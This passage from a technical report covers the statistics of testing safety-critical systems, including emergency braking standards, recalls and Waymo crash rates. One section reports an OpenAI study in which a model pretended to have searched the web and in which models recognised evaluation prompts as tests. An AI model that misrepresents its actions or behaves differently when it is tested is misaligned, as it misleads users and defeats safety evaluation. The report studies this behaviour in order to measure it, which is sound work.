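$$\text{test: } 0.001 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + 0.999 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 2 \text{ per million}$$

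$$\text{real use: } 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 11 \text{ per million}$$

The true failure rate is about 5.5 times the rate in testing. If the company runs 280,000 trials, there is a 57% chance that all of them pass. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 10.7 failures per million, which is below the true rate. The method therefore gives a wrong bound 57% of the time, though it is supposed to do so at most 5% of the time.

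Road testing samples scenarios in the right proportions if the cars drive where and when customers will. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) treats road miles as a random sequence of scenarios from the operating distribution, which makes road testing a special case of scenario-based testing. Engineers who choose their scenarios have to correct the proportions afterwards.

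Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains the correction with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat photos and 100 dog photos measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%, and both testers would have found it if they had weighted their results by the real proportions. For failure rates the weighted estimate is

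$$\hat{R} = \sum_c w_c \frac{k_c}{n_c}$$

where $w_c$ is the share of condition $c$ in real use, and the system failed $k_c$ times in $n_c$ trials under that condition.

The shares are hard to find. Wiesbrock's main case is obstacle detection for driverless trains, where the conditions include weather, track curvature, signals and crossing traffic. Nobody can estimate by hand how often every combination occurs. In his method, engineers specify how often each feature occurs and how the features depend on one another, and an algorithm computes the probabilities of the combinations.

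Reweighting can't add information that the test didn't collect. In the low-sun example, only 280 of the 280,000 trials take place in low sun. Even if all of them pass, the failure rate in low sun could still be about 1%, which would contribute about 107 failures per million demands in real use. The correct bound is ten times the naive one because low sun is ten times as common in use as in the test. Without evidence about where failures occur, a test with no failures gives the tightest bound when its mix of conditions matches real use.

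The correction also assumes that the failure rate is the same throughout each condition. If all the low-sun trials were on dry roads, reweighting them can't show how often the system fails when a wet road reflects the sun. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the conditions until the failure rate within each is likely to be uniform, though he concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible. Reweighting also can't help with a condition that has no trials. For example, a lender that has never lent to taxi drivers can't find out how often its model fails for them by weighting its other customers differently.

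Some conditions also change in response to the system. He and colleagues separate conditions the system hardly affects, such as the weather, from those that react to it, such as people who interact with a robot. They propose evaluating the system under a reasonable worst case for the second group. Lenders have this problem when brokers learn which answers a credit model rewards and applications change as a result. No weighting of last year's applications will reproduce the new ones.

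### How far tests are from real use

Driving researchers often measure representativeness as a statistical distance between the conditions in a set of test scenarios and those where the car will operate. Earlier methods took the real-world frequencies from a dataset and treated them as known. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats them as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through to the final score. This matters a great deal for rare conditions. If 10,000 recorded braking demands include ten in low sun, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

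Even with exact frequencies, a good score is compatible with a large error in the failure rate. Total variation, a common distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of situations. In the low-sun example it is only 0.9 percentage points, yet the failure rates differ by a factor of 5.5. A distance that doesn't account for where the system fails can't show whether a mismatch matters.

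Comparing predicted with actual failure rates is more informative, and OpenAI has done this for its language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

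They compared this method with a standard test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The standard test did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Results from such tests can also differ from real use because the model can recognise the tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the runs from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

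Replaying real conversations still left some errors. In the worst case, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, outdated conversations would have thrown predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5, so the mix of situations was the smaller part of the problem. Car simulators also differ from real driving, as a later section discusses.

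These results come from a company studying its own products, using data that outsiders can't inspect. The method can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

### Estimating the rate of unseen kinds of failure

Reweighting deals with conditions that the tester knows about. Some failures have causes that nobody has thought of, and the Good–Turing estimate can be used to predict how often these will occur. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is named after him and Alan Turing.

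Imagine a test fleet that records 200 false activations in 10 million miles. Engineers sort them by cause: 120 from shadows of overpasses, 50 from guardrails, 18 from steel plates in the road, and 12 from causes that each occurred once, such as a drifting balloon. The estimated probability that the next false activation has a new cause is the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

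$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

This is because the last event's cause is new only if none of the other 199 events shares it, and exactly 12 of the 200 events have a cause that no other event shares. If the order of events is random, the last one is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that its cause is new is 12 in 200.

The same 12 events, over 10 million miles, give an estimated rate of 1.2 false activations per million miles from new causes, compared with 20 per million from all causes. If the engineers eliminate every cause they have seen without introducing new faults, about 1.2 per million will remain.

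This estimate is noisy. Its mean squared error under the least favourable distribution is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). With 200 observations, the typical error is then 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate of 6%. If every observed cause has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, and the tester again needs a bound.

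The answer also depends on how finely situations are divided into kinds. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply the idea to wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. They estimate the share of real use that falls into situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. When they divided 14 activities into 78 situations by sensor angle and intensity of movement, the poorly covered share rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in hospital records and conclude that the method is general. The hospital result is weak evidence for this, because the data were 275 admissions sorted by detailed diagnosis code, and almost any sample that small will look sparse when divided so finely.

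Testers can sensibly count two failures as the same kind if one repair would prevent both. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, allow this definition and derive an upper bound on the probability of a new kind of failure, which remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they grouped into 538 kinds. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have produced a new kind of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that this figure had fallen below 10%. Cars need rates thousands of times lower, and for a limit of one new kind of failure per million trials, the rule of three still requires at least 3 million trials.

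### Koopman's heavy tail

If developers repair each failure they find, the rate of unseen failures determines how much safer the system becomes. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer, has argued that repairs may achieve very little. He compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles and then drive a billion test miles (Koopman, 2018). The surprises come from 100 causes for the first car and from 100,000 much rarer causes for the second. The table gives his figures and the number of causes seen only once, which is calculated from them.

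| | 100 causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises from one cause | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Causes seen at least once | all 100 | about 1,000, or 1% |
| Causes seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Miles per surprise after every repair | no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The repairs make the first car safe but the second only 1% better. The second car's surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that very rare causes together account for much of the total.

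Before any repairs, both cars have the same failure rate, but the Good–Turing estimate is practically zero for the first and 990 per billion miles for the second. The second estimate amounts to one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. Developers can therefore check which car theirs resembles by counting the incidents whose cause they have seen only once.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman writes that a heavy tail "could" defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing, and that it will help to generalise from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations. Whether the cycle fails depends on how many surprises each repair prevents. If retraining a car on one fallen tree also teaches it to handle fallen lamp posts and ladders, the 100,000 causes may need only a few hundred repairs. The cycle will hit a ceiling if each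 repair covers only the case that prompted it. The large software systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite had a tail of this sort.

In his slides, Koopman (2026) still calls it impracticable to train on enough edge cases. His remedy, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is remote assistance, where a person helps a car in a situation it can't handle. But the car first has to detect that it needs help and reduce the immediate danger, so a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow won't request help.

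### Which old trials still count

Earlier results can be a poor guide to how a system behaves after a repair or update, though the size of the change varies. In the study by Williams and colleagues, 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when OpenAI replaced one model with the next.

Moving an unchanged car to a new city is the simpler case. If the car's failure rate in each situation is the same in both cities, the engineers can reweight the old trials by how often each situation occurs in the new city. The old trials provide no evidence about situations that the old city didn't have, such as sharing the road with trams. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives each city its own failure rate and connects the two through the company's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. *Reusing Operational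 Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that, under this approach, the old miles help, but each additional mile helps less. This is because more driving in the old city can't show whether the new city is like it. The section on prior evidence explains the Bayesian calculation.

For a software update, engineers can replay recorded drives through the new version. If the new version would have given the same commands throughout a drive, the drive would have gone the same way, so the old result also counts for the new version. Suppose the old version drove 10 million miles without a failure and the new one would have acted differently on 1% of them. The unchanged 99% still support a bound of about 0.3 failures per million miles of driving. To show that the changed 1% adds no more than another 0.3, the engineers need 100,000 failure-free miles in those situations. On public roads that takes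 10 million miles, the same as repeating the whole test, but on a track or in a simulator they can test only the situations that changed.

A lender can do the same with old applications. If the old and new credit models both approve an applicant for the same loan, the lender can use the repayment record to evaluate both models. The lender has no repayment record for applicants whom only the new model approves, a problem discussed in a later section.

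Replay can badly mislead engineers if the update repaired failures from the same record. In Koopman's second car, each of the 1,000 or so repairs changes the car's behaviour only where it had failed. The rest of the billion miles is unchanged and free of failures, so the rule of three gives a bound of 3 failures per billion miles. The true rate is 990 per billion, because 99% of the causes remain. The unchanged miles have no failures only because the engineers took the failures out, so they have to count the repaired failures to estimate the remaining rate.

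## Track tests and defect reports on automatic emergency braking

Regulators rely mainly on track tests and owners' complaints to learn how often automatic emergency braking fails. On a track, engineers know how many trials they ran, but they can test only a few of the situations that drivers meet. Complaints come from real driving, but they don't show how many miles were driven or how many failures went unreported.

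### The tests in FMVSS 127

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. In its collision tests, a car approaches a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin and must warn the driver and brake in time to avoid touching it. The table summarises these tests using the eCFR text.

| Target | Situation | Test speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stationary | 10–80, or 70–100 with the pedal pressed | Day |
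| Car | Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 with the pedal pressed | Day |
| Car | Driving 12–40 m ahead at the same speed, then braking | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult | Crossing from the right | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult | Crossing from the left | 10–60 | Day |
| Child | Stepping out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult | Standing in the car's path | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult | Walking ahead of the car in the same direction | 10–65 | Day and dark |

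In some runs, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, to imitate a driver who reacts but brakes too gently. The tests in the dark cover dipped headlamps and full beam separately. The combinations of situation, light and pedal use make 20 test conditions, most of them with a range of speeds.

Two more tests check for false activations, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart.

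The tests take place on a dry, smooth surface, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. Engineers must not drive towards a low sun or under a bridge, and they keep other stationary objects at least 7.4 metres from the car's path. The tests therefore exclude overpasses and guardrails, which truck drivers have blamed for false activations. The standard requires the system to work at up to 145 km/h when approaching a vehicle and 73 km/h when approaching a pedestrian, but the tests only go up to 100 and 65 km/h.

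### Why NHTSA allows no failed runs

A car that touches the target in one run doesn't comply, however many other runs it passes. NHTSA had considered a more lenient rule. Its consumer rating scheme, the New Car Assessment Program, required cars to reach the target speed reduction in only five runs out of seven. Twelve carmakers, suppliers and trade groups supported repeat runs for the new standard, while the motoring club AAA and two others opposed them. NHTSA rejected repeat runs in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the notice that introduced the standard. It argued that repeat runs suit new technology, whereas emergency braking is mature, and that a system shouldn't fail in ideal conditions, especially with a pedestrian ahead.

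The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade body, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. It pointed out that the standard sets no limit on the number of runs, so NHTSA could repeat a test until the car failed. It also listed reasons why a car might stop in time in one run but not another. The temperature of the road surface alone can change the stopping distance by about three metres.

In its reply that November, NHTSA (2024) rejected the comparison with an older braking standard that allows several attempts. That standard allows several because human test drivers differ in how well they brake, but in the automatic emergency braking tests a robot presses the pedal. NHTSA added that the track, the mannequin and the aim of the headlamps stay much the same from run to run, so repeating a test wouldn't average out their effects.

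The two sides also disagreed about whether carmakers could meet the standard. The best car in NHTSA's 2023 tests avoided contact in every test except some with a braking car ahead, which it hit at about 5 km/h or less. NHTSA also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every IIHS run at 70 km/h rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in model year 2024. Pedestrians were harder to avoid. Of the 2023 systems that IIHS rated, 17% avoided the mannequin in every daytime condition and 11% in every nighttime condition.

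Volkswagen and Toyota asked NHTSA to allow contact at low speeds, such as up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would lead to one more pedestrian death, three more serious injuries, 31 more moderate ones and 2,192 more minor ones a year, and refused.

The carmakers' objection that matters most for failure rates was that a car tuned to avoid every contact would brake unnecessarily more often. NHTSA called this speculative. The petitioners had supplied no data on how much false activations would increase, and NHTSA knew of no source for such data. Its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the false activation rate would stay the same as in the existing fleet.

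### What a pass shows

In its research on cars approaching another vehicle, NHTSA ran each combination of scenario and speed five to seven times. If a car passes seven runs of one scenario, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35$$

A car that hits the child mannequin in one run out of three would still pass all seven runs about 6% of the time. Five clean runs out of five bound the failure rate at 45%, and a single clean run bounds it at 95%. The carmakers' proposal would loosen the bound, since a car that passes exactly five runs out of seven could have a failure rate of up to 66%.

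These figures assume that runs are independent, but seven runs with the same mannequin on the same track are hardly independent. For a car that passes seven runs in each of the 20 collision conditions, the bound on its average failure rate across those conditions is 2.1% if all 140 runs are independent, and 14% if the seven runs in each condition always give the same result.

The rule puts more pressure on carmakers than these bounds suggest. If runs are independent, a car that fails 1% of them has only a 24% chance of passing 140 in a row. To have a 95% chance, it can fail no more than about once in 2,700 runs. US carmakers certify their own cars, and a company that wants to be confident of passing a government test has to aim for a failure rate far lower than the test could demonstrate. Any evidence that it reached that rate comes from the company's own testing.

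A short test is much better at exposing a bad system than at showing that failures are rare. A system that fails half the time has less than a 1% chance of passing seven runs, so a pass establishes a minimum capability in the tested situation. Fixed speeds and standard targets also make large differences between cars easy to see. If one car passes all seven runs and another fails all seven, the chance of the 14 results splitting that way between two equally good cars is 1 in 3,432. If the second car fails only two runs, the chance is 23%, and the test hasn't shown that either car is better.

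Passing a false-activation test is weak evidence that false activations are rare. Suppose a car meets a steel plate once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure). Seven clean runs over the plate are consistent with a chance of braking as high as 35% each time, or up to 350 false activations per million miles from plates alone. Showing that plates cause less than one per million miles would take about 3,000 clean runs, and those runs would not test how the car responds to bridges. NHTSA calls the two tests "not comprehensive" and concedes that nobody could list every situation that might cause a false activation and repeat the tests often enough to estimate a rate. It relies instead on its legal power over defects, investigating complaints and seeking recalls.

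### The proposed two-year delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for meeting the standard from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of September 2030. Two years earlier, NHTSA had told carmakers that the 2029 deadline was practicable, citing rapid improvement in test results. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and the agency cites the trouble model year 2025 cars had at high speed and in low light.

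The notice also gives a commercial reason, which Land Line quotes. Carmakers make engineering and marketing decisions years before a car goes on sale, and NHTSA fears that they would be unable to certify some models in time and so could not sell them.

The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts its proposed two-year extension. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) correctly describes the extension as a proposal. Some press reports, such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, treat it as final, an understandable mistake because NHTSA's own headline uses the word "extends". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposes the change as "an unnecessary delay".

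NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, and has allowed 60 days for replies. It criticised the carmakers in 2024 for not providing this data.

### Hyundai's 376 reports

Hyundai's May 2026 recall shows how much a complaint-based rate depends on guesswork. According to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026), the recall covers more than 421,000 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles from model years 2025 and 2026. Software in the front camera could make them brake too early or unexpectedly. Hyundai received 376 reports about the system between 28 October 2024 and 27 April 2026. Four of them described crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries.

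Turning these counts into rates requires an assumption about mileage. If each vehicle drove an average of 8,000 miles during those 18 months, the total is about 3.4 billion miles, which gives one report per 9 million miles and one reported crash per 840 million miles. The 8,000 figure is a guess, but it is plausible for vehicles that dealers sold gradually over the period. If the vehicles drove half as far, both rates would double.

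Under-reporting could change the first figure far more. A driver whose car brakes for a shadow may be annoyed, or may assume the car detected a real obstacle, and drive on without telling anyone.

| Share of false activations that owners report | Miles per false activation | False activations in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 million | 376 |
| One in 10 | 900,000 | 3,760 |
| One in 100 | 90,000 | 37,600 |
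| One in 1,000 | 9,000 | 376,000 |

The last row amounts to almost one false activation per vehicle. The 376 reports are compatible with every row. They are also compatible with rates lower than the first row's, because some drivers may have complained about justified braking.

Drivers are probably more likely to report a crash, so underreporting should affect the crash figure less, but that figure has more random error. With four crashes, the Poisson formula gives an upper bound of 9.15 expected crashes, or one per 370 million miles. That bound allows for chance in the number of crashes, but not for crashes that Hyundai never heard about or for a wrong guess about the mileage.

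The 18 complaints in the Freightliner investigation show how incomplete an early count can be. The investigation covered about 250,000 trucks, according to Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, NHTSA's defect investigators had reviewed hundreds of reports, including 24 of a crash, 13 of an alleged injury and one of a death. A rate calculated from the 18 complaints would have been too low by a factor of at least ten, even before considering drivers who reported nothing.

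### Defects that an average rate hides

Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, issued a smaller recall in November 2026. The radar software in some trucks doesn't save its settings correctly and goes back to a default. The truck then calculates positions as if its radar were mounted further left than it is, and may brake for a slow or stationary object in the next lane. By 4 November, Paccar had received eight reports and eight warranty claims, with no injuries. It recalled more than 6,000 trucks but estimates that only 0.1% of them, or about six, have the fault.

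Suppose each truck had driven 10,000 miles (another invented figure). Eight reports in 60 million miles is one per 7.5 million miles, which looks about as good as Hyundai's record. But if all eight came from the six faulty trucks, those trucks braked for nothing at least once per 7,500 miles, while the other trucks didn't have the fault at all. The average rate would mislead a buyer, whose risk depends almost entirely on which truck they get. A track test of one randomly chosen truck would have a 99.9% chance of missing the fault.

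NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022 after drivers of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars reported sudden drops of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing in front of them. It found that the events were unrelated to automatic emergency braking and happened while drivers were using cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver assistance systems. A count of emergency braking failures should therefore exclude these events, and their rate should be calculated over the distance driven with those other systems on.

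The number of Tesla complaints also changed for reasons that are hard to separate. It rose when Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, which may have made the cars worse. It rose again after news of a recall over phantom braking, which may only have prompted more owners to complain. Later it fell from 45 incidents in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before NHTSA closed its inquiry. NHTSA cited the fall, Tesla's software updates and the low risk of injury as reasons for closing it. The updates it credited date from 2022, so they don't obviously explain why complaints more than halved between 2024 and 2025. Owners may have become used to the braking, sold their cars or received better software later.

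Complaints still help in finding defects. Engineers can trace a fault from a few detailed reports, as Paccar did, without knowing how often it occurs.

### Crashes prevented on the road

Rear-end crashes are common, so researchers can measure the benefits of emergency braking much more precisely than they can measure false activations. The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. It combined equipment records with police reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) by MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership.

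MITRE (2025) reports that vehicles with emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit the rear of another vehicle. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for model years 2021 to 2023. Systems that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. NHTSA's 2024 notice cites an IIHS estimate of a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but the IIHS and MITRE studies cover different crashes. PARTS has since published a separate study of injury crashes, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

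Researchers who do such studies often don't know how far each car drove. They commonly measure exposure by crashes that the system shouldn't affect, such as those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle in front 1,000 times, and vehicles behind hit them 1,000 times. For cars with emergency braking, the numbers are 500 and 1,000. The ratio has halved, so the estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle in front is 50%.

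False activations can bias this method in favour of the system. If they cause another 100 drivers to run into the cars with emergency braking, the ratio for those cars becomes 500 to 1,100 and the estimated reduction rises to 55%. Researchers can avoid this by using another kind of crash for comparison, if they can find one that emergency braking does not affect.

The 49% reduction also measures only the benefit of having the system, not its rate of missed activations, so it doesn't mean that the system misses 51% of demands. In some of the remaining crashes, the system may have braked and made the impact milder, and in others the driver may have been pressing the accelerator. WardsAuto reports that the researchers plan to examine whether systems had activated when a crash occurred.

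Even so, the result helps put Hyundai's four reported crashes in proportion. US light vehicles had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019, or roughly two per 3 million miles of driving. At that rate, the recalled Hyundais would have hit the vehicle in front about 2,200 times in 3.4 billion miles. If emergency braking prevents half of such crashes, it prevented about 1,100. Even if Hyundai heard about only one in 50 of the crashes that false activations caused, there were 200 such crashes. The comparison is rough, and the crashes may differ in severity, but it suggests the cars were safer with the faulty system than with no system. The recall was still worthwhile if the new software has fewer false activations and still stops for real obstacles.

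### Moving the detection threshold

Whether software can avoid both missed and false activations depends on how well it separates emergencies from harmless situations. In simplified terms, a braking system gives each situation a danger score and brakes if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed activations but increases false ones. Hyundai described its camera software as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes, which here meant that it braked too readily.

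In an invented example, a braking system meets one harmless but confusing situation per mile and one real emergency per 100,000 miles. Its scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 in harmless situations, a mean of 6 in emergencies, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Every missed activation leads to a crash, and so does one false activation in 100.

| Threshold | Emergencies missed | Missed activations per million miles | False activations per million miles | Crashes per million miles |
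|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.013 | 1,350 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.23 | 32 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 16% | 1.6 | 0.29 | 1.6 |

At a threshold of 3, the system errs at the same rate in emergencies and in harmless situations, about once in 740. But harmless situations are 100,000 times as common, so nearly all of the errors are false activations. A threshold of 4 results in the fewest crashes of the three thresholds, although the system misses 17 times as many emergencies as it does at a threshold of 3.

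Suppose the carmaker has to pass 140 track runs without a failure, and the system scores emergencies on the track as it does on the road. The system has an 83% chance of passing with the threshold at 3 and a 4% chance with it at 4. The company would have good reason to choose 3, even though that causes 25 times as many crashes. Testing two false activation scenarios might not prevent this choice, because at that threshold the system brakes in only one in 740 harmless situations. This conflict is the basis of the carmakers' objection, though it is probably weaker for real cars, since emergencies should be easier to recognise in ideal track conditions than on the road.

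NHTSA answered that better sensors and software can reduce both errors, and the arithmetic supports this. If the average score in emergencies rises from 6 to 8, a system with a threshold of 5 misses only 0.13% of emergencies and still has 0.29 false activations per million miles. The carmakers' objection holds for systems that can't be improved enough before the deadline. By proposing two more years, NHTSA has accepted that many systems may need more time.

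## Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to measure some of their crash rates directly. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, which publishes its mileage. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver, almost the 275 million that RAND calculated a test would need if no one died. Over that distance they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. It is less certain that they also have fewer fatal crashes.

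### How researchers compare a fleet with human drivers

Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers requires a count of the fleet's crashes, its mileage and a benchmark rate for human drivers. The crash data come from NHTSA, whose Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The mileage comes from the operator.

For the benchmark, Waymo uses police crash records and official traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles only and without freeways. It then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. For a fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre, the matching benchmark is 4.8. If that fleet has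 2.8 crashes per million miles, it is 42% better than human drivers, although the unweighted average would make it look no better. (These numbers are invented.)

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers aren't reported to the police, and Waymo raises its injury benchmark to allow for this. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 increases it by 47%. Waymo's injury rate is 82% below the corrected benchmark and would be about 74% below the uncorrected one. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavorable to Waymo.

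The crash rates for driverless fleets and human drivers must also both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

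The last step is to calculate an interval that allows for chance. Waymo uses the exact Poisson method, which extends the upper bound from the zero-failure tests and adds a lower limit. If the fleet has three crashes, the upper limit is 8.77, the expected number of crashes at which there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. The lower limit is 0.62, the expected number at which there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing both limits by the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance gives an interval for the ratio of the fleet's crash rate to the human rate. Chance variation in the human count hardly matters, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

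### Waymo's results from 57 to 271 million miles

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 85% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 39% to 99%. Waymo acknowledged that the result rested on "a small number of events", which a news article, *Waymo is still good at avoiding serious distraction and death*, puts at two.

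Waymo has since updated its figures several times. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which the observed count can be calculated. For March 2026, Waymo reports a reduction of 94.05%, or 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies about three crashes where 50 were expected. All intervals in the table use the exact Poisson method and treat the expected number as known. For the first row, this gives a slightly narrower interval than the published one.

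| Driverless miles | Serious crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million (to January 2025) | 2 | 13 | 85% | 46–98% |
| 170 million (to December 2025) | 3 | 38 | 92% | 77–98% |
| 220.6 million (to March 2026) | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83–99% |
| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The best estimate has moved by only ten percentage points, but the lower bound of the interval has risen from 46% to 85%. An error in the benchmark could account for the whole of the latest result only if the benchmark were too high by a factor of more than six.

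However, the count of three may be too low, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report and marks the case as unknown until then. Serious crashes are therefore most likely to be missing from the newest miles. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%. That would still be a large difference, so the delay affects the exact percentage more than the conclusion.

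Estimates are firmer for more common crashes. Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction, and inferred that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. But 841 is an estimate rather than a minimum. It depends on the benchmark, and would be about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

### The independent study by IIHS

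The insurer-funded institute IIHS has checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the police-recorded figures for human drivers unchanged and removed minor crashes from the driverless figures. They collected every federal report from July 2021 to December 2024, merged duplicates and discarded cases such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. They then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

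Those cars had driven 50 million miles, so they crashed 1.28 times per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas crashed 4.06 times per million miles, again excluding freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The institute's human average gives Los Angeles much more weight than Waymo's mileage there justifies, but matching the average to Waymo's mix of cities only changes the reduction to 67%.

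The judgement about police reports affects the answer far more. Before that step, the data included 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the rate for human drivers. Counting only the 25 crashes that Teoh and colleagues were sure about, the "yes" cases, would make the rate 88% lower than for human drivers. They took a cautious middle course and also counted every "maybe". As a check, they found that the federal data mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, so their categories match reported police involvement, though imperfectly.

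The results vary between cities. The intervals below come from the exact Poisson method, applied to the study's counts.

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
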